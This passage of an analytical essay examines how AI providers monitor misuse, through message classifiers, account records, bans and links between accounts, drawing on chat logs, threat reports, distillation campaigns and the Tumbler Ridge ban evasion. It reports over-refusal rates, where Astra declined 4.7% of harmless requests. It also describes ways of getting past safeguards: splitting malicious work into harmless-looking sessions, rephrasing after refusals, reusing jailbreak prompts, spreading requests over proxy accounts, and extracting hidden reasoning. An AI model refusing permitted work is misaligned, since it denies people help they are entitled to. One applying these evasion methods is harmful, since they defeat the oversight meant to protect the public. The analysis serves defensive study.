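Message-level controls also work without any history. They can catch newcomers, who wrote many of the attacks on Wikipedia, and they can judge a new API customer's first request. When a key is stolen, the account's history is misleading because it belongs to the victim. OpenAI runs a monitor for harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative. On one OpenAI interface, some requests carry no lasting conversation label, so the monitor can check them one at a time but can't join them into a sequence.

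The third advantage is equal treatment. If the classifier sees only the text, two people who send the same request get the same result, whatever they did last month. When it makes a mistake, the user loses one answer, and the mistake doesn't count against them later. This still isn't completely fair, because a classifier that misreads malware analysis will do so for every malware analyst. But the mistakes don't add up to a ban, whereas they did for the researchers and novelists in the worked example.

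How much a provider can rely on message-level controls depends on how many dangerous requests those controls miss. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra together with its safeguards. According to OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it failed to answer also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. About one in six of the requests it should have refused still got through, although SecureBio has noted that responses other than refusals can vary widely in how dangerous they are.

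Even a perfect message-level classifier would miss some misuse. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps into a harmful whole, across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Someone could ask how a company's login system works one day, and ask for a script that tests many passwords on another. Both requests have ordinary uses, and the danger may be apparent only when a monitor considers them together.

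### The case for keeping a record

A provider that keeps no record of past requests gives an attacker unlimited tries. OpenAI accounts for repeated tries in its own tests. In one, an attacking program can adapt its approach after each answer, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Passing gets harder as the number of allowed attempts increases.

SecureBio's figures can show what a ban would add. Suppose someone needs five useful answers to make progress with a dangerous project, and each request independently has a 17.1% chance of getting one. Without a limit, they would need about 29 requests on average. Now suppose the provider bans an account at its third refusal. To succeed, the person must get five answers with at most two refusals along the way, and the chance of that is:

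0.171⁵ × (1 + 5 × 0.829 + 15 × 0.829²) = 0.0023, or about one in 440.

The terms in brackets cover zero, one and two refusals before the fifth answer. A filter that lets through one dangerous request in six would be a weak defence by itself but a strong one when combined with a ban.

If one answer is enough, the ban helps much less, because the offender has a 43% chance (1 − 0.829³) of getting at least one answer before the third refusal. An account record is therefore more useful when an offender needs more answers. For biological weapons, OpenAI's hypothesis is that a beginner working with a known pathogen would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. It therefore worries less about one reply getting past one layer of defence, and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow people down. An expert who lacks only one piece of information might need only one reply.

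The calculation is also too optimistic in two ways. Attempts are not independent, because a person who finds a jailbreak that works can reuse it. A banned person may also open another account and keep the answers they already have, so the ban's protection depends on how well the sign-up process keeps them out. In the example, they would need eight or nine accounts on average to collect all five answers.

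The same ban would quickly catch innocent people. If Astra fails to answer 4.7% of a biologist's harmless questions, the third refusal comes after about 64 questions on average, perhaps a few weeks' work. A provider can't sensibly ban people for three refusals in total, which is a good argument for OpenAI's milder steps and its invitation to apply for professional access.

A person's behaviour after a refusal may reveal more than the number of refusals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, suggest that apps look for many near-duplicates of requests the model has already refused. In their example, someone asks a company's travel assistant for a phishing email, supposedly for a security test. After several refusals, the person gradually steers the assistant towards writing one. A filter that checks only the last message may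 find nothing wrong, but the full sequence shows the person repeatedly pursuing the same goal.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend watching for sudden changes in what a user wants, such as a move from ordinary questions to requests for sensitive data. They propose a design but don't test these signals. They call similarity among refused prompts a strong indicator of jailbreak attempts, but this is doubtful, because the wrongly refused requests in Campbell and colleagues' study also tended to resemble one another. People also naturally rephrase a request that was refused by mistake.

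A monitor could look at what changes between attempts. After a refusal, an honest user might narrow the question or drop the risky part. A person attempting a jailbreak is more likely to keep the dangerous part and present it differently, first as a story and then as a school exercise. A language model that reads the attempts in order may distinguish these two patterns, but a count of refusals can't. We can't assume this method works until someone measures how often it misjudges people like the students in Campbell and colleagues' competition.

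### When an app hides its end users

Every kind of account record must be attached to someone. If an app sends all its requests under one key and without user labels, only its developer can connect a suspicious request to a person. The provider can block the reply, warn the developer and eventually cut off the whole app, but the developer has to find the user in the app's logs and stop them.

A label lets the provider do more of this. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* says the safety identifier replaces an earlier field, "user", that had the same purpose. A block works only if the blocked person can't sign up again, so the sign-up advice in OpenAI's safety guide matters to the provider too. The guide recommends that users register and log in, suggests linking the log-in to an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account, and notes that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces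 the risk further.

The developer may also have to deal with a blocked customer's complaint with very little information. According to OpenAI's *Safety*, a technical reference for developers, a notice about a user contains an identifier, a type ("warning" or "deactivation") and a reason, which can be empty. A developer who receives a deactivation notice without a reason would have to work out from the app's own records what the customer did wrong.

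Microsoft leaves the decision to the developer. Its optional dashboard shows an abuse score between 0 and 1 for each labelled end user, how that score has changed, and the number and share of the user's requests that were abusive. Showing both the number and the share helps a developer distinguish a heavy user from a persistent offender. The developer has to send the labels and set up a database for the results. Microsoft advises developers to check the score against other information before they slow down or suspend anyone.

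In the mid-2025 version of this dashboard, the categories are hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. A user who seeks help with hacking may therefore not appear on the list, and a developer who relies on it might think the app is better covered than it is.

OpenAI's approach is safer for the most dangerous requests, because a developer may be slow to act or have no security staff. The case for Microsoft's approach is stronger for milder violations, because the developer knows what the app is for. A request for a fake log-in page is less suspicious in an app for security training than in one for wedding invitations. The developer may also know whether the user has been a paying customer for five years or signed up an hour ago.

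A gateway between the app and the provider adds another possible point of failure, because it has to pass the label on. Vercel's gateway has a field for this, but the app must still fill it in.

Labels also depend on the developer's honesty. A safety identifier is a string of text that the app supplies, and nothing in it proves that it represents a person. A dishonest developer could attach a new one to every request so that no user built up a record. An honest developer can cause a similar problem by using session numbers for visitors who don't log in, since the same person then gets a new label on every visit.

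The provider therefore needs a record of the whole organisation as well as of each label, which brings back the problem of size. It could reduce that problem by comparing each app's flag rate with those of similar apps and looking at how the app uses labels. An app with nearly as many labels as requests might have many one-time visitors, or it might be making up its users. The provider could ask the developer which it is before punishing anyone.

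## Public chat logs and threat reports: is AI misuse concentrated too

AI companies have the records that would show how misuse is divided among accounts, but they don't appear to have published the figures. Outsiders have to rely on weaker sources, namely chat logs that researchers have released and reports in which AI companies describe some of the people they have banned.

### Users without accounts

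The best public log for this purpose is WildChat, from the Allen Institute for AI. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) offered free chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. The first release has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

Visitors didn't need an account, so the researchers recorded each visitor's IP address and browser details. Before publication they replaced each of the 204,736 addresses with a hash, so anyone can group the conversations from one address without seeing the address itself. As on Wikipedia, addresses only roughly match people, and some visitors' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation.

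*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) is about as large and comes mostly from a website where people compare chatbots. It can't show how abuse is spread over users because nothing links two conversations by the same person. According to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), each conversation comes with the model's name, the language, the results of OpenAI's moderation classifier, and a note on whether personal data was removed.

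Flags are common in all these logs. In WildChat, at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46% of users' messages, though both agreed on only 3.73%. In the LMSYS data, OpenAI's classifier flagged 5.4% of conversations. In *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection from five chatbot services, one classifier found toxic user messages in 6.8% of conversations and another found them in 9.7%.

Most of the flagged content is sexual rather than misuse that helps someone cause harm. Sexual content made up 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged in WildChat, and appeared in 62% of the flagged LMSYS conversations. The classifier's other categories at the time were harassment, hate, violence and self-harm, so it had none for fraud, hacking or weapons. Zhao and colleagues warn that an anonymous service may attract people who want to write things they wouldn't write on a site that requires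 registration.

### At least 30% from about 200 people

Nobody appears to have published how WildChat's flagged conversations are divided among its users, but another study's totals are enough to calculate a minimum. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) sorted WildChat's 573,453 English conversations and found that 195,271 asked for fiction, including role-play and erotica. They merged IP addresses in the same state that had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. The busiest 2% of fiction users, or about 200 people, accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations.

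The classifiers labelled 94,870 of the English conversations toxic, and 67,744 of those were fiction. The less busy 98% of fiction users had at most 39,054 fiction conversations between them. Even if all of those were toxic, the busiest 200 people must have had at least 28,690 toxic fiction conversations, which is 42% of the toxic fiction and 30% of all toxic English conversations. If heavy and light users' stories were toxic equally often, the 200 would account for at least 57% of all toxic English conversations.

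Toxic requests in WildChat therefore seem more concentrated than personal attacks on Wikipedia, where accounts with five or more attacks wrote a little over a fifth of the total. However, the 200 people wrote most of the fiction of every kind, so the figure doesn't show that they were more inclined to toxic requests than anyone else. Heavy users have a large effect on the totals in this log. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share of the English conversations fell from 34% to 7.1%.

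The result also depends on whether the busiest addresses belong to individuals. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which uses a larger release of WildChat, treats very busy addresses as probable shared networks. It excludes any address with more than 161 conversations, or linked to more than three countries, states or languages. These limits removed 0.2% of the addresses but 21% of the conversations. The 200 heavy fiction users averaged more than 750 conversations each, so a similar rule would have removed many of them.

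At least some of them seem to be individuals. The most prolific one started nearly the same story, about characters from one video game, thousands of times over several months, which a café full of strangers would not do. Flags on near-copies of one story are strongly correlated, so thousands of them may be hardly better evidence than a single flag.

Zhao and colleagues published one table that counts both uses and users. It covers seven well-known jailbreak prompts, which appeared 9,845 times and came from at most 1,297 users, or 0.6% of the total. These users sent such prompts an average of at least 7.6 times each, while the average address had five conversations of any kind. People who try to get around a model's rules evidently tend to try again. But the averages don't show whether a few of them made most of the attempts. For example, 211 users sent the most common prompt a total of 3,903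 times. They may have sent it about 18 times each, or one person may have sent it 3,000 times.

Many of the jailbreak prompts were exact copies of texts that circulate online. A message-level filter could detect those on first use, without any information about the sender.

### The missing calculation

WildChat is public, so a researcher could measure the concentration properly:

1. Run a current classifier that covers fraud, hacking and dangerous science over every message, and have people check a sample of the flags.
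2. Group the conversations by address and browser details. Do the analysis with and without the busiest addresses.
3. Rank users by their number of violations, and calculate the share that comes from the top 0.1%, 1% and 10%.
4. Reassign the violations to conversations at random and calculate the same shares again. The difference between the real and random results is the concentration that volume can't explain.
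5. Rank users by their violations in the first half of the period, then measure the same users' share in the second half.

The fourth step matters a great deal here because the busiest 2% of users had more than 80% of the fiction conversations, so random reassignment within those conversations would also give them more than 80% of the toxic ones. The last step shows how much abuse a company could have prevented by acting on early records.

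An AI company could do this with account numbers instead of addresses, and could publish the shares without revealing its thresholds or any customer's identity. It would have to report accounts, end users and organisations separately.

### Operations made of ordinary requests

Threat reports come closer to serious misuse than public chat logs do. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and several consisted largely of ordinary-looking requests.

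In the clearest fraud case, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played many of the supposed members. In two weeks, over 4,700 personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep chatting. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of a normal role-play or companion app, and Anthropic says the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". The evidence was the number of personas and the studio's software. Investigators saw documents describing a feature that switched on only during app store review, and code that tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

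The second case is an influence operation that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. Its software sent Claude requests to write or rewrite news articles to a fixed length and format, as a real publisher's software might. But across the account, the same story appeared in versions with opposite political slants for different audiences. The articles went to about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms and used invented journalists' names. Investigators linked the sites through their shared hosting and found that on one day in September 2025 the sites had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. The network produced at least 8,913 articles but attracted few real readers.

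In the third case, an Iranian operator used free Claude accounts, spread over 16 organisations, to develop spyware and fake log-in pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. But the operator also split projects into harmless-looking web development tasks, and the safeguards worked less consistently when each small, separate session covered only one piece. Anthropic saw the operator build and test these tools but did not see them used in live attacks.

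Adding up flags would have helped little with the dating apps, because the individual messages contained almost nothing a classifier would flag. Investigators had to compare messages with each other and with outside evidence. A system that summarises an account's activity, like the one Sumers and colleagues describe, could find such patterns, but it would also turn up honest companion apps and news agencies that send similar requests, so a reviewer would need to find out what the customer was doing.

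Sometimes a reviewer can reinterpret all of a user's other messages in light of one frank one. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane", but also to write briefings to a superior that openly described ways around European trade controls. A longer record gives users more chances to reveal their purpose in this way.

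It is less clear that account monitoring would have found these operations. Anthropic was already investigating influence operations in the region when it identified the French network. A tip from OpenAI led it to another operation, in Kenya, where one person had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources as ways of finding cases. The company doesn't explain how it first noticed the dating apps or the Iranian spyware. The reports are good evidence that account records help once an investigation has begun, but much weaker evidence that an automated account score would prompt one.

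A provider may also see only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a growing number of offenders who appeared to use several companies' models. The dating studio, for example, used other companies' models to edit profile pictures and suggest replies for its human workers. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation in which a fake research organisation published mostly original work by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Little of that activity would have appeared in any ChatGPT account.

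### Why caught accounts look persistent

The threat reports describe only some of the people the companies caught. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They were a subset of the accounts it banned in that period, chosen because it had enough detail about the attackers' techniques. Someone who asked one harmful question and left would rarely provide enough detail to be included.

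An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose 10,000 people each make one harmful request and 50 people each make 100. The 50 repeat offenders make 5,000 of the 15,000 harmful requests, or a third. If every harmful request has a 1% chance of exposing the account behind it, each repeat offender has a 63% chance of being exposed (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The provider will catch about 100 of the one-time offenders and about 32 of the repeat offenders. Those 32 will have made about 97% of the harmful requests from the accounts it catches. A report based on those accounts would make misuse look extremely concentrated, even though two-thirds of it came from people who offended once.

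The reports also don't give the total number of harmful requests, the number of accounts that made them, or how many innocent accounts showed similar patterns. OpenAI comes closest, with an estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than others use it to carry them out. It also says people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. Together, these statements suggest that scam-related misuse happens at least several hundred thousand times a month, but they don't show how many accounts are responsible.

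Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence, combining information from its Gemini models with the company's own research and the work of its Mandiant unit, which investigates break-ins. Mandiant's work can reveal attacks that left no trace in Gemini, so the report depends less on banned accounts. But victims who never notice a break-in don't call investigators, so this evidence can't be used to calculate a rate either.

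### How much repetition misuse needs

Without a measured distribution, the best guide is how many requests someone must make to do harm.

| Kind of misuse | Requests needed | Is harassment a fair guide? |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, mass fraud, influence operations | Thousands to millions | Yes for concentration, but the messages may look harmless |
| Sustained computer intrusion | Dozens or more, sometimes within hours | Partly |
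| A single dangerous answer | One | No |

Mass fraud is probably even more concentrated than harassment, because software lets one offender send far more messages than any person could type. The dating apps generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, nearly as many as all WildChat users sent in almost 13 months. Stopping one such operation therefore removes much misuse. The second claim from harassment research, that an author's past helps a classifier judge the next message, is less useful here because the dating studio's record contained friendly conversation rather than the recognisable insults usually found in a harasser's.

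An intrusion usually takes many steps, so an account builds up a history, but this may happen very quickly. Anthropic describes one attacker who went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Aggregating activity by account could help if it is done continuously and measured in requests rather than days. Intrusions are also harder to monitor for than harassment because legitimate security testers go through many of the same steps.

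The harassment studies offer almost no guidance on detecting a single dangerous answer, but dangerous work can involve more than one. One researcher in Anthropic's report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Another user produced a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Anthropic doesn't assert that either user intended harm, but the cases show that the length of a user's record can vary greatly within one field.

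The grant application came through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so most of that account's history concerned other people. Claude's classifiers did not block the work, partly because it was explicitly about weakening a virus. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology will require verifying who users are, using information about accounts and institutions.

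A message-level flag can also start an account-level investigation. In another biology case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Because of that one request, Anthropic investigated the sender and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to AI models.

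## One actor with several accounts: distillation campaigns and Tumbler Ridge

The platform behind the chikungunya request gave many researchers access through one service. Sometimes one company or person instead uses many accounts, so no single account shows how much they have done. In both cases, aggregating messages by account combines the wrong set of messages.

### 24,000 accounts and three companies

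Distillation means training an AI model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Copying a competitor's model this way takes an enormous number of answers, and collecting them all through one account would attract attention.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude through over 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

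MiniMax alone had almost four-fifths of the exchanges. But the exchanges in total were spread across about 24,000 accounts, with an average of about 670 each, so banning an average account would have removed only 1/24,000 of the total. A ranking of accounts like the ones for Wikipedia and Reddit would therefore have made the misuse look diffuse, even though one company was responsible for most of it.

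The accounts were not equally busy. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of them, which works out to an average of between 3,400 and 17,000 exchanges per account. A monitor could notice that much activity, but many honest business customers are just as busy.

Reading single messages would not have helped much either. In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the sender asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, a request any real analyst might make. The prompt was suspicious only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

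### Four prompts per user

The typical account did far less in a campaign against OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of how it works through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from users because it can help others reproduce the model's abilities.

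The earliest activity dates from the first week of July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 4,000 users send 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

That is an average of four prompts per user over two days. If OpenAI had relied on the classifier and four-flag limit from the worked example, a user who sent exactly four such prompts would have reached the limit only if the classifier caught all four, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or 13%. At that rate, the company would have found about 520 of the 4,000 users. Across all the accounts, the same classifier would have flagged about 9,600 similar prompts in two days, which would be hard to overlook.

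The 15,000 users may not all have worked for the same organisation. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people acting on behalf of Moonshot, but says it is unclear whether all of the activity was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot.

### How a company links accounts

To find accounts with a common owner, a company looks for details that unrelated customers rarely share. Anthropic names several kinds of evidence in its three cases:

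| Company accused | What connected the accounts to each other or to the company |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

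Metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as when and where it was sent from. Timing can link accounts because software that spreads work over many of them tends to leave regular patterns. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek spread its work this way partly to get more answers per hour and partly to avoid detection. Content can also link accounts when hundreds of supposedly separate customers send variations of one prompt.

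None of these links proves common ownership, and the base-rate problem with messages also applies to pairs of accounts. One million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If one offender runs 1,000 of those accounts, 499,500 of the pairs are true links. A signal that finds all of them but also matches one in a million unrelated pairs will produce about 500,000 false links, so about half its links will be wrong.

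Following chains of links is even riskier. At that error rate, each innocent account has one false link on average. If the rate doubled and the false links were random, about 80% of all accounts would be connected to one another through chains. A company that banned every account connected to an offender could then ban most of its customers.

Requiring two signals to match removes most of these errors. If each signal matches one in 10,000 unrelated pairs and the two are independent, both will match only about 5,000 unrelated pairs, or 1% of the links found. But the staff of a small firm may share a card, an internet connection and working hours, so both signals will often wrongly link the same people.

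OpenAI does act against whole networks of accounts. It has been closing thousands of linked accounts a week, and at times tens of thousands, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. If 1% of 20,000 closures in a week were mistakes, 200 innocent customers would lose their accounts.

### Resold access and stolen keys

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies used proxy services, which resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. OpenAI had already complained to Congress that DeepSeek was using third-party services to hide where its accounts came from, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

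*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes a grey market of these proxies, known as "transfer stations". It also describes companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

A proxy network spreads each customer's requests over many accounts and mixes many customers' requests in each account. If it spread one customer's 1,000 requests at random over 20,000 accounts, they would land on about 975 different accounts, nearly all of which would receive only one. Each account's record would consist mostly of other people's requests, so counting flags per account could not identify that customer or fairly describe any other. Linking the 20,000 accounts reveals the reseller, but the AI company still has to work out which requests came from the same customer. Banning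 the accounts also cuts off customers whose only violation was using an unauthorised reseller.

OpenAI's usage policies from November 20, 2026 require approval for intermediaries that provide access to its models, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report from 机器之心, another Chinese technology outlet. The rule lets OpenAI act against an unapproved reseller without showing what each customer did. OpenAI could also make approval conditional on labelling customers, although a dishonest reseller could invent the labels, just as a dishonest app developer could.

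A stolen key needs a different response, and the owner's past requests can help reveal the theft. If a key has been used to translate product descriptions every weekday for a year and is then used to probe other companies' networks at night, theft is a likely explanation, but the company may instead have hired a security team. Blocking the dangerous requests, suspending the key and asking the owner about them would deal with both possibilities. Banning the owner's whole account would punish the victim without stopping the thief from using another stolen key.

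### Tumbler Ridge: one person and two accounts

On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company's vice president for global policy described what had happened in a February 26 letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026).

OpenAI's automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police, because the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for doing so.

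The shooter also had a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting people who return after a ban, including those banned for violating its rules on violence, but the system missed her. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the account only after police had named her. OpenAI then gave the account to the police.

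These are the company's own admissions. The plaintiffs' allegations in the lawsuits over the attack are weaker evidence, as is a September 2026 account of the shooter's chats in *Mother Jones*. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources.

Account-level monitoring worked in June 2025 to the extent that it found a dangerous account and people reviewed it. But the ban applied only to that account, and the dangerous person behind it could use another. The second account started with a clean record. If OpenAI had connected the two accounts, even an ambiguous message on the second could have justified a human review.

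O'Leary doesn't explain when the shooter opened the second account, whether it was flagged, or why the detection system failed. The date matters because a check at sign-up might have stopped an account opened after the ban, but not one she already had. OpenAI found the account once it knew her name, which suggests that the account contained some identifying detail. That detail might not have been enough beforehand, since many people share a name and searching for a known suspect is much easier than searching for unknown evaders among hundreds of millions of users.

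We also can't tell from these facts whether finding the second account would have prevented the killings. A second ban could have led to a third account. A report to the police would have concerned the person, whichever account she used, so the decision not to make one may have mattered more than the failure to link her accounts.

OpenAI has since made its criteria for contacting police more flexible, reasoning that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing a target, means and time. O'Leary writes that the company would now report the account it banned in June 2025. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases, and DW reports that OpenAI has also set up a direct channel to the police.

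O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, with priority for the most dangerous offenders, and periodic checks of the thresholds that the automated systems use. Prioritizing dangerous offenders makes sense because even weak evidence that one has returned can justify a mild response. A one-in-ten chance that a new account belongs to someone banned for planning violence is far too low to justify a ban or a call to the police, but high enough to have a person review the account's next flagged conversation.

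### What gives returning users away

Nobody knows how many banned users come back, because the most successful ones go unnoticed. The best data come from Wikipedia, where anyone can see what an account has edited. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) uses 8,551 pairs of accounts from Wikipedia, each a banned account and a later one by the same person. The pairs include only evaders Wikipedia identified, so the count is a minimum and can't be used to calculate what share of banned users return.

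The new accounts often resembled the old ones, with similar usernames, edits to the same pages and a similar writing style. Simple classifiers trained on such features predicted which malicious users would later evade a ban with an AUC of 0.78, and recognised an evader's new account early with an AUC of 0.85.

Matching a new account to the right banned one worked best, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97. Each match scores 1 if the correct account ranks first among the candidates, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on, so an average of 0.97 means the correct account was nearly always first. But matching is useful only once a company suspects that someone has returned. The early detector's AUC of 0.85 means it would score a random innocent account above a random evader's about 15% of the time, which is too often to justify automatic bans.

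Accounts that one person runs at the same time leave other traces. In *An Army of Me* (2017), Srijan Kumar, Justin Cheng and colleagues studied these "sockpuppets" in nine online discussion communities and found that two accounts run by the same person were more likely than two ordinary accounts to join the same discussion at the same time.

Distillation accounts resemble sockpuppets because their owner runs them in parallel and needs similar work from all of them, so timing and content are good evidence that they are linked. A person who returns alone after a ban leaves less evidence. ChatGPT has no public pages that a banned user keeps returning to, and someone who now asks about homework or recipes may write nothing like their old messages. But AI companies have longer private texts than Wikipedia, and often payment details, so Wikipedia's results are only a rough guide to what they could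 do.

### Devices, cards and identity documents

At the start of November 2026, OpenAI limited how many paid ChatGPT accounts can use the same device or payment card. ctsd's *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), a note from a German IT firm, explains that the limits rely on payment details and device fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its combination of technical features. Changing browsers or hiding one's location therefore doesn't easily get around them. Logging out of one account doesn't free a place for another. OpenAI has not published the exact limits.

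The limits seem mainly commercial. According to ctsd, they are meant to stop people from combining several cheap subscriptions instead of buying a more expensive plan. But they also give OpenAI evidence about which accounts belong together and make it more awkward to run dozens of subscriptions from one computer.

They would do much less against a single returning offender. 机器之心 lists only paid plans (Go, Plus and Pro) as affected, so a banned person could try a free account. Even on paid plans, a limit loose enough for a family computer would allow a second account.

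A few days after the limits appeared, users complained of a wave of account closures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) calls the reports unverified. Many of the reports involved shared accounts or resold API credit, but some users said they had only used their accounts normally. OpenAI had not commented when 机器之心 covered the closures, so the reports are weak evidence about the limits' purpose or error rate.

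Phone verification is another common check. It limits new accounts only if numbers are hard to get in bulk, so it matters whether a service accepts internet phone numbers and whether one number can be used several times. OpenAI's help pages on phone verification cover both questions.

An identity document is harder to replace than a phone number or a payment card, and one person can usually get only a few. OpenAI's organisation check, which ties each ID to a single account or organisation, is therefore the strongest of these links, though it also intrudes more on privacy. The verified person may still not be the one sending the requests, because they can sell access or have their API key stolen.

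Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. This is less of a burden on other users than stricter verification for everyone, but offenders can look for the next weakest route.

### The careless and the determined

A well-supported objection to all these measures is that they catch people who reuse a card and miss those who get a new one. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts in the distillation campaigns, others replaced them within hours. The NSA, CISA and the FBI describe software that automatically switches to another route when a company blocks one. MiniMax was also quick to adapt when Anthropic released a new model mid-campaign, redirecting nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

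Yet determined offenders can be careless too. DeepSeek had money and skilled engineers, but its accounts still shared payment methods. Moonshot's requests contained metadata that matched its senior staff. Running thousands of accounts creates many chances for a mistake, and a single mistake can expose many accounts at once. But Anthropic caught these campaigns, so we can't tell from them how many better-disguised ones it missed.

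The main reply to the objection is that monitoring doesn't have to catch everyone to be worthwhile. 新智元 describes OpenAI's aim as making copiers get less material, pay more for it and work more slowly. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's cases had cost $20 to set up, about the price of a month of ChatGPT Plus. The total would be $480,000, or 3 cents per exchange. If Anthropic had closed accounts ten times as quickly, the same campaigns would have needed 240,000 accounts and $4.8 million, or 30 cents per exchange.

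An AI company might be willing to pay that. It would have more trouble finding 240,000 convincing combinations of card, phone number and device, and each reused detail would give the defender another way to link the accounts. Banning a whole network also removes accounts the offender has paid for but not fully used.

The same reply is much weaker for a lone person who plans violence or wants one dangerous answer, because they need only one more account and pay the extra cost once. Requiring $20 and a new phone number for an account that was free might stop someone acting on impulse, but is unlikely to stop someone who has planned for months. Account controls therefore raise costs most for distillation, spam and mass fraud, which need many accounts.

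Some defences work without identifying anyone. In OpenAI's tests, attacks designed to extract protected reasoning succeeded an average of 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). At those rates, 16,000 attempts would succeed about 8,600 times against the older model and 32 times against the newer one, however many accounts the attacker used. Real attackers may find methods that the tests did not include.

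This protects the model's hidden reasoning, but a competitor can still train on the answers that customers receive. 新智元 describes another OpenAI experiment, in which models trained on full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries and final answers. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes a copy worse but doesn't prevent it, so OpenAI still has a reason to look for accounts that collect answers in bulk.

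The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, to make them less useful as training data. Unlike a ban, this may not alert the offender that it is time to switch accounts. But a wrongly suspected customer may rely on the worse answers.

Companies can also share what they know. The agencies found that the Chinese companies spread their work over several providers to avoid detection at any one of them. Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing could expose a campaign that looks small to each provider, but a false link could then lock an innocent customer out of several companies' models at once.

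## Strikes, bans and appeals at Facebook, Anthropic and OpenAI

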